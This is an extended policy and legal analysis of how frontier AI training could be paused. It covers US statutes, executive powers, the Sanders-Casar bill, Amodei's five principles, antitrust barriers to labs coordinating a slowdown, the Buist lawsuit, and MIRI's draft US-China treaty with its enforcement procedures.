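Congress might also override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. By November Republicans were circulating similar language, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court, since an executive order cannot cancel a state law. The White House (2026) has also proposed a national policy framework, which is not law. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption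 of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state laws for three years.

None of these efforts has produced a federal law that overrides the states. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections, though a federal standard could follow. If such a standard covered the development of models as well as their use, but included no power to halt training, California could not add that power.

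### Export controls and emergency powers

Export controls carry some of the harshest penalties in American AI policy, but they apply only when something crosses a border or a foreigner receives controlled technology. In January 2025, the Commerce Department extended them to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May, before companies had to comply. The rule would have limited where labs could send the weights, but it would not have stopped them from training the models.

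A determined government could stretch export controls to cover some AI work inside the United States. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as an export, so the Commerce Department could require a licence before a lab's foreign employees worked with advanced training methods. This would badly disrupt labs that employ many foreigners, but their American employees could continue the work.

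Presidents base most economic sanctions on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad, a president can block transactions that involve foreign-owned property. A president could use the act to cut a Chinese lab off from American cloud services, but it is poorly suited to stopping an American lab from training on its own chips. Government lawyers might argue that the lab's foreign investors or imported hardware bring it under the act. Judges may well be sceptical, since the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the act does not authorise tariffs, even though it allows the president to "regulate" imports.

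The Defense Production Act lets the president make domestic companies put defence orders ahead of others, and allocate scarce materials and facilities. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that made labs report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A later president could probably demand such reports again. A president could also try to stop a run by claiming the lab's chips for defence work, but Congress wrote the act to increase production, and no court has approved using it to stop production. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

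If a president issued an emergency order to pause without clear authority from Congress, a lab might obey while it sued, but it would have a good chance of winning because of a precedent from the Korean War. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to avert a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so.

### Europe and China

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce its risks and protect its weights. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can also demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them.

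These powers depend on the European market. The act exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, so a lab that kept a new model for internal use could largely ignore it. The Commission still has some indirect influence over training, because few labs would want to spend billions on a model they could not sell in Europe.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI also exempt research that isn't offered to the public as a service. But the Chinese government rarely needs a specific statute to stop a company. In November 2020, regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021, they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi days after its parent company listed in New York, and a year later they fined the company about $1.2 billion. A lab ordered to stop training would be unlikely to overturn the order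 in court.

Stopping every lab and keeping them stopped would be harder. China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining is a useful comparison because miners also run large numbers of specialised chips. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from more than 40% that spring to zero in July, then returned to about a fifth by September. The estimates rely on internet addresses, which miners can disguise, so mining may never have stopped completely. A frontier training run is harder to spread across many sites than a mining business, but the ban suggests that even Beijing would need inspections to enforce an order to pause.

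### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has so far relied on promises from the companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had begun to use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the title does not refer only to superhuman systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of controls and audits at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

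1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this work and receives the auditors' reports.

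Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord creates no legal duties. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for breaking it and noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. The text allows that some of it might later become law. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

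None of the four layers limits the size of a training run, how fast capabilities may grow, or how soon a lab may use a new model to build the next. The accord could still help enforce a later pause, because an outside auditor and a board committee would already be in place to receive reports of a forbidden run. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to discuss safety standards, though antitrust law may limit what they can agree about the pace of development.

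### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on other advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Before introducing the bill, Sanders and Casar published a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, with a broader definition. It included systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

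The pause would start at once and apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more, ten times MIRI's proposed cap. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to the sponsors' summary, companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means losing the legal right to exist.

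This way of ending the pause gives a lot of power to whoever controls the new department. A president who liked the pause could leave posts empty, and a Senate minority might be able to delay confirmations or funding. Setting up the department could also take a long time even if everyone acted in good faith. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but it opened a year later and had no Senate-confirmed director until 2013. A new AI department would have to compete with labs for specialists, so the temporary pause could easily last more than a year.

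The main criticism of the bill is that it would outlaw models people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites a provision that would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that current models can automate research to build smarter AI. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so prosecutors would not always have to prove intent.

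This criticism is right, judging by the wording that Reason quotes. The ban on possession might even apply to someone who had downloaded a capable open-weight model. Congress could fix much of this by exempting models that existed before the law, or by making a precursor trait grounds for a government review instead of a crime. The definition of a precursor would still be a serious problem. It covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

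Even some people who want strict regulation oppose the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, argues that a permanent ban by one country goes too far. The bill's supporters inside the labs include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

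Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support. He would have to define recursive self-improvement from scratch, because the September bill uses the term only once, without defining it.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", yet the legislation he outlined on 30 November would let the government stop a particular training run. Universal rules are necessary, in his view, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk however careful the others are. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the five principles:

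1. Risk assessments by companies, and disclosure of serious incidents.
2. Mandatory testing, backed by a government power to block releases, internal use and training.
3. Embedded evaluators at every frontier company.
4. A speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Moderation of the rate at which capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The power to block training could stop a lab for as long as its model failed the tests. The fifth principle is closer to a general slowdown but much harder to write into law, because it needs a legal measure of progress. METR's estimates for Anthropic vary widely, which shows how imprecise such a measure can be.

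| | Sanders-Casar bill | Amodei's principles |
|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Development of all systems at or above 10²⁵ FLOP | Training or use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk |
| When it would stop | As soon as the law took effect | After a risk assessment or test |
| When work could resume | Once the new department had staff and rules | Once the government accepted the risk |
| Existing models | Probably illegal if they have a precursor trait | Legal unless the government blocks them |
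| Status in December 2026 | Introduced but not passed | An outline, not a bill |

Amodei's approach requires officials to find a danger before they can act on it, which is a weakness for a government that thinks the next few models may be catastrophic. The Sanders-Casar bill avoids this by stopping every model above a certain size, including many that would have been harmless. A statute could combine the two approaches by requiring a licence for every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP and letting the agency suspend all licences at once in an emergency.

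Neither route is likely to become law soon. Dozens of AI bills were before Congress in September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and any that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that they will try to regulate AI but that Trump will veto what they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may be willing to cooperate.

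A Republican bill from Senator Josh Hawley would fine developers at least $1 million a day for refusing federal testing, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill went to a Senate committee in September 2025. It would do little to stop training, because its text on Congress.wiki defines deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". A lab could train a model and use it to build a better one without deploying either.

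### What a workable statute needs

Congress clearly has the power to regulate an industry that sells across state lines, so the difficulty is in drafting the law. The law's trigger should be a number, such as the planned FLOP of a training run, with clear rules for counting the compute used in post-training and earlier checkpoints. Congress would have to set this threshold carefully, because courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws in 2024, and they expect explicit permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic importance. Better algorithms would gradually make any fixed threshold less effective, so the statute should also say how far the agency may lower it.

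Anthropic models the agency on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA can act fast. In January 2024 it grounded about 170 Boeing 737 MAX 9 aircraft the day after a panel blew out of one in flight. But it had let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the earlier 737 MAX 8, and FAA officials did not fully understand a flight-control system that contributed to two crashes and 346 deaths. An AI agency without enough specialists would depend on the labs in the same way. Ordinary civil-service pay is capped at just under $200,000 a year, so to hire them Congress would have to allow higher salaries, as it does for the Securities and Exchange Commission.

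The agency would need to be as fast as the FAA, because 100,000 chips can complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. A stop order should therefore take effect immediately, with a hearing afterwards. Inspectors would need access to job logs and data centres at short notice. American courts usually require a warrant for surprise inspections of a business, but a company can accept inspections as a condition of its licence. The charter in the Sanders-Casar bill could serve as such a licence.

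Penalties have to outweigh the gain from cheating after allowing for the chance of getting away with it:

fine > gain ÷ chance of detection

Suppose a secret run would earn a lab $10 billion and there is a 43% chance that someone reports it, as in the earlier example of a hundred people in one lab. The fine would have to exceed $23 billion to make the run unprofitable on average. At $1 million a day, Hawley's minimum fine would take about 63 years to reach that sum, and the EU's maximum would reach it only for a company with a turnover of about $775 billion. Prison sentences help because executives cannot pass them on to investors. An easier measure is to reduce the gain by making the lab delete the forbidden model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission had the photo company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

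Court review protects labs from officials' mistakes and political grudges. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials cannot block models through "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Courts would have to hear appeals within days or weeks, sometimes with the technical evidence sealed, while the stop order stayed in force. The statute should also expire on a set date unless Congress votes to continue the pause. This keeps an emergency measure from becoming permanent through inaction, but it also gives labs a date to prepare for.

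A president might still not enforce the law. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then postponed enforcement repeatedly, for about a year in total. A pause statute could reduce this risk by letting state attorneys general ask a court to stop a forbidden training run.

### Free speech, property and firms that leave

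A lab could challenge a pause as a restriction on speech, since American courts have held that computer code can be speech. But courts also let governments regulate what code does. A compute cap applies regardless of what a model might write, so judges would probably ask whether it serves an important government interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law under this kind of test, largely because it deferred to Congress on national security.

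A ban on research would be far easier to challenge in court than a limit on large training runs, especially if it stopped scientists from publishing. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Lawmakers who want a pause to survive legal challenges therefore have a reason to limit training runs first and restrict publishing as little as possible.

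Labs and their investors might also claim that a pause takes their property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. That claim would be hard to win against a temporary pause. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Courts would weigh the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the public purpose. A lab that could still sell its existing models would have lost less than the Tahoe landowners. Its claim would be stronger if the pause had no end, or if the government seized its chips.

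The threat to move abroad is more practical. Casar says some people in the industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Roll Call quotes his answer that other industries do not get to set their own risk tolerance. A lab that left would need to take its weights, staff and access to chips. The government could require an export licence for the weights and block the export of American chips to the lab. It could also restrict the staff. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and some American employees of Chinese chip companies stopped work within days.

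Amodei wants controls on chips and remote computing alongside domestic rules. These controls would also make it expensive for an American company to move abroad, but they would have much less effect on a foreign lab that already has its own chips and staff. A court in San Francisco could not order that lab to stop.

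## Whether competing labs may lawfully agree to slow down

No American law clearly orders a pause, so the labs could try to arrange one among themselves. But antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors, possibly including a joint promise to hold back new models. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) concludes that even if the labs could check on one another, Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against signing such an agreement.

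### Why a pause can look like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which means weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without hearing any justification.

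Agreements between competitors to restrict output are usually per se illegal. When oil companies agree to pump less, drivers pay more for petrol. An agreement between labs to stop developing stronger models would similarly give their customers less than competition would have, even if the labs never discussed prices.

The closest American precedent is a 1969 case in which the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution. The companies settled without admitting anything, so no court ruled on whether agreeing to slow down research is illegal per se. The labs would also say their case is different because they were delaying something dangerous rather than something that protected the public.

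Arguing that a slowdown is for safety may not help the labs much. Under the per se rule, a court would not hear the argument. Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to the labs, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But a lab would have to risk years of litigation to find out. Customers who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

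The legal risk also depends on the design of the pause. Felstead compares versions of the 2023 scheme by Alaga and Schuett, in which one lab's failed safety test leads the others to stop similar work. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is little to challenge legally. A signed agreement is the riskiest version. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one lab's failure would still restrict another lab's output. The terms that would make competitors trust a pause, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

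### What counts as an agreement

A plaintiff under Section 1 has to prove that the companies agreed, which is harder than showing that they behaved alike. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territory. They cited one chief executive's public remark that competing there might make a quick dollar but would not be right. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company could have had its own reasons not to expand.

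By the same reasoning, several chief executives can publicly say that AI is moving too fast without having agreed to anything. Each may have read about the same incident and reached the same conclusion.

An agreement can be public and unwritten. In 1939 the Supreme Court ruled against film distributors that had all received the same letter from a cinema chain, which asked them to impose restrictions on other cinemas. Each distributor could see that the others had received the letter, and they then imposed the restrictions. The Court held that joining a plan while knowing that others were invited was enough to form an agreement. A public essay that invites competitors to slow down might have the same effect as that letter, but only if they then slowed down because of it.

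### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in Northern California on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay. They are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of a wider class of customers. They want triple damages, a jury trial and a court order against the alleged agreement.

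Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They argue that the labs' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' endorsements were the acceptance. Amodei had written that the labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or for legislation. The day after that, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say the talk of a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. They do not claim the safety concerns are fake.

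*The Buist lawsuit credibly argues...* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes the plaintiffs as paying subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini who say these products will improve more slowly than under full competition. It also mentions an alleged working group of the labs that dates from July. ChatGPT wrote the analysis, so it is best treated with some caution.

Lehane's confirmation is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence. Private talks between competitors and a public call to limit the pace of progress are more than the telephone customers had in 2007. That may be enough for a judge to allow discovery, in which the labs would have to hand over emails and meeting notes. However, the talks could have been about testing methods or incident reports, and no public evidence shows that the labs agreed on a date, a rate of progress or a compute limit. The case against SpaceXAI looks weaker still,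 because Lehane did not name Musk's company as part of the talks, though Musk praised the essay.

The plaintiffs will find it even harder to prove harm. They sued within a week of the essay, before any slowdown could have affected their subscriptions. They would also have to show how good the models would have been without a slowdown, which would be difficult because METR could not measure Anthropic's pace precisely even from inside the company.

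If they could prove harm, a small loss for each customer would add up. Suppose 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month and slower progress makes the service worth 5% less to them. Each loses $1 a month, so the damages for a year would be

20 million × $1 × 12 × 3 = $720 million

American law makes each member of a conspiracy liable for all the damages, so any one of the companies could have to pay the whole sum.

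News outlets had reported no ruling in the case by early December. Anthropic has since delayed a training run, but says it made that decision alone. The plaintiffs would have to show that the delay was part of a deal.

### Lawful routes to a slowdown

| Route | What the labs could agree on | Legal protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab acts alone | Nothing | Strong, because there is no agreement | The least careful lab can carry on |
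| Joint safety standards | Tests, safeguards and incident reports | Fairly good | Limits on pace may not qualify |
| Advance review | Whatever federal officials clear | Partial | Customers and states can still sue |
| Statutory exemption | Whatever Congress lists | Strong, if it also covers state law | Congress has to pass it |
| Government order | Nothing, because each lab obeys separately | Strongest | It needs a law that does not yet exist |

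A lab can lawfully stop on its own. Axios reports that Altman said the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. That pause needed nobody else's consent. A conditional promise is closer to an unlawful agreement. Anthropic said in June that it would expect to pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same, which a plaintiff could call an offer. OpenAI goes further in its charter, promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that OpenAI could stop competing by itself, but the rival would presumably have to agree to be helped.

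Joint standards already have some protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. It covers joint testing and the exchange of research results, but expressly excludes agreements to restrict output. Labs could therefore develop a common test for dangerous behaviour with less legal risk than if they agreed to wait 90 days after running the test. Felstead suggests amending the act to allow temporary limits on output that respond to a specific danger.

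Evan Miller of the law firm V&E also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for collective safety work than the waiver debate suggests. But competitors can still collude under the guise of setting standards. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with supporters to vote down plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court later ruled that they were not immune from an antitrust claim.

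Labs could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which officials say whether they would challenge a particular plan. The review need not take long. During the 2020 pandemic, the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) aimed to answer urgent requests within seven days. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them. A favourable letter would reassure a lab's lawyers but would not prevent another lawsuit like *Buist*.

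Congress has granted antitrust exemptions before. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats, and Felstead proposes something similar for AI risks. That would protect an exchange of incident reports but not a joint decision to stop training. The Defense Production Act might go further. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Medical suppliers coordinated their deliveries under this provision during the pandemic. For a pause, the attorney general would have to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work, and using the act to reduce output would invite a legal challenge.

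A binding government order would largely remove the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. Encouragement from officials is much weaker protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court said that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if government employees had quietly approved of their scheme, so the labs could not rely on the White House Accord to excuse an agreement on pace. But they may lobby together for a law that orders all of them to slow down. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when the companies hope to hurt their competitors.

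### The fight over an exemption

The idea had some support in Congress before Amodei's essay. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The essay drew far more attention to the idea, and opposition came within days.

On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for an antitrust exemption while also lobbying for regulation. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024, so he may still be open to new guidance.

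Two Republican senators rejected an antitrust exemption the same day. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) quotes Ted Cruz's advice to companies that say they are about to destroy the world: "How about, stop." Josh Hawley said he would never let three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together". Hawley sponsors the bill that would fine labs for refusing federal tests, so he does not object to regulating them. Cruz's advice is legally sound, since any lab may stop by itself, but a lab that did so would bear all the losses while its competitors continued.

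The Trump administration rejected the idea even more bluntly in October, calling it "moat-digging". A moat is business slang for whatever protects a company's profits from competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. In his essay, Amodei had asked for a narrower waiver for safety conversations. That would let labs compare test results, but a slowdown also needs protection for what they decide to do afterwards.

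Antitrust specialists are less hostile to cooperation but not much more supportive of an exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected short answers from experts with varied politics. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One thought existing law was enough and suggested a standards body, while another wanted the government to regulate AI in advance instead. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination. Another objected to letting officials weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing the 1978 engineers' case.

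Several contributors rely on the rule of reason to distinguish legitimate cooperation from collusion. This would work for shared tests, but a court that treated a pause as a plain restriction on output would not apply the rule of reason.

### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Critics also accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Semafor reports that David Sacks called Anthropic's approach a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He has also said that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

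Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doesn't doubt Amodei's sincerity, but argues that every part of his plan would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when he proposed it, and that the company would revise any part that got in its way. Karpf also objects to letting the industry regulate itself. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the engineers beside them, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

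Amodei replies that Anthropic has argued for regulation for years even though doing so brought accusations of this kind, and that the company accepted embedded evaluators before asking anyone else to. Its June proposal also exempted small developers. But his argument that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" supports the critics' case, because a cartel also protects its members from competitors.

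How much a slowdown protects the leading lab depends on the rule. If one lab is three months ahead and every lab halves its pace, the second lab needs six months to reach the leader's present position, so the lead doubles in calendar time. If a fixed cap stops the leader instead, the second lab catches up in three months. New companies could also grow until they reached the cap, though none could overtake the leaders by building a better system. The objection that a slowdown serves the leading labs is therefore stronger against slowing every lab's pace than against a pause with a fixed cap.

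A government order to slow down would protect the labs from antitrust claims, but the leading labs could still be accused of acting in their own commercial interest, since they could help write the order. That interest is a good reason for someone else to draft it, though it is not evidence about how dangerous the next models will be.

### Europe

An American exemption would not protect the labs in the European Union, where they also sell their models. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty bans agreements between companies that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million under this article because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the arrangement.

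European law is more open to a safety argument, at least in principle. Companies can defend a restrictive agreement if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves some competition in place. The Commission's 2023 guidelines also count benefits to society at large when the affected customers are a substantial part of those who benefit. Labs could argue that preventing a catastrophe helps their customers along with everyone else, but they would have to prove it. A pause that stopped all the leading labs at once might also leave too little competition to qualify. If the defence failed, the Commission could fine each lab up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

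## What an international agreement would contain and how it would be enforced

Neither the United States nor China can order the other's AI developers, such as OpenAI and Moonshot, to pause. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but others did not, developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The draft agreement they wrote for MIRI is meant to prevent both outcomes. Its fifteen articles include provisions on the budget and on when one country may attack another's data centres.

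### A coalition run by two countries

Under the draft, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit other countries later. The Council sets policy, approves a budget that its members fund, and appoints a director-general to a four-year term, renewable once. It can act only if every member agrees. The director-general runs the Coalition Technical Body, whose staff track chips, check what they compute, review research and collect reports from informants and intelligence agencies. Either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

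Other countries in the coalition could request inspections and suggest amendments, but they would have no vote. Scher and colleagues modelled the Council on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. That board has 35 members and can outvote any single member. A two-member council can change the rules faster, and it reflects who leads in AI. But India or France would have to give up frontier AI indefinitely under rules they could not change.

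Every member country would have to enforce the FLOP cap and the research ban at home. It would also have to either let inspectors monitor its chip factories or close the factories, and switch off any data centre whose work inspectors could not verify. Its citizens could not fund, teach or host forbidden research, even in countries outside the agreement. The technical body could use less intrusive checks at some sites, because armies and intelligence agencies would not want foreigners in their data centres. This would make the agreement easier to sign, but governments would be most likely to cheat at secret military sites.

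The coalition would need Taiwan's cooperation, but China regards the island as its own territory and would object to it signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest an inspection arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories similar to the one for its nuclear sites. Taiwan is not a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, but it says it follows the treaty's principles, and it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect those sites under a three-way agreement with the United States.

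American ratification could be difficult too. Two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, and in 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which President Clinton had signed three years earlier. A president could sign an executive agreement instead, but unless Congress also passed a law, labs could challenge the orders that put it into effect.

A member could leave after 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, wording common in arms treaties. During those months it would have to give up its large clusters and chip-making machines or make them permanently inoperable. A country that left would probably want to use its chips, so it would have little reason to obey this rule. Notice periods are also easy to abuse. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993, suspended it one day before the three months ran out,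 and argued in 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers that they left out of the draft, such as installing switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's clusters, or moving important data centres to third countries that could confiscate them.

### Less demanding agreements

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP two years before MIRI did, but with far fewer provisions for enforcing it.

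| | Miotti's treaty | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Founding members | Any two states | The United States and China |
| Existing models above the cap | Illegal to possess or use | Legal to run on monitored chips |
| Who runs it | A yearly conference, until members agree on an agency | The Council and the technical body |
| Inspections | Members promise to negotiate a procedure | Within 24 hours of the Council's approval |
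| Response to a violation | A report to the UN Security Council | Deadlines, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Notice to leave | Six months | Twelve months, and the member gives up its large clusters |

Miotti's treaty is stricter than MIRI's draft about existing models, since governments would have to shut down many popular chatbots. Otherwise it is much weaker. Two states with no AI chips could bring it into force, and the United States, China and Russia could each veto a response in the Security Council. One useful feature that MIRI's draft lacks is that governments would hold regular drills to show that they could stop a training run or cut off access to a dangerous model.

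Amodei would start with an easier step, a ban on obviously dangerous uses, then move on to testing before release and finally to a limit on the speed of AI self-improvement. Each step would require closer inspection of the other country's labs than the last.

A ban on helping terrorists make a pathogen might hold with little checking, because every government has its own reasons to want it. The ban would not stop a government that wanted the weapon for itself. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and secretly built up a huge germ-weapons programme.

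Governments could partly verify a promise to test models before release, because releases are public. But a lab could submit one version for testing and sell another, or keep its strongest model for internal use. To verify a limit on the pace of AI development, inspectors would have to know which models a rival country's labs use in their own research, and for what. That would require about as much access as verifying a full halt, and a violation would be harder to prove.

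### From a suspicion to a military strike

If one government suspected another of breaking MIRI's agreement, enforcement would normally go through six steps:

1. The suspicious government gives its evidence to the technical body, which passes everything it learns to both Washington and Beijing.
2. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain.
3. If the explanation is not good enough, the Council can order a challenge inspection, which means a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The accused government must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave. No country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.
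4. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions.
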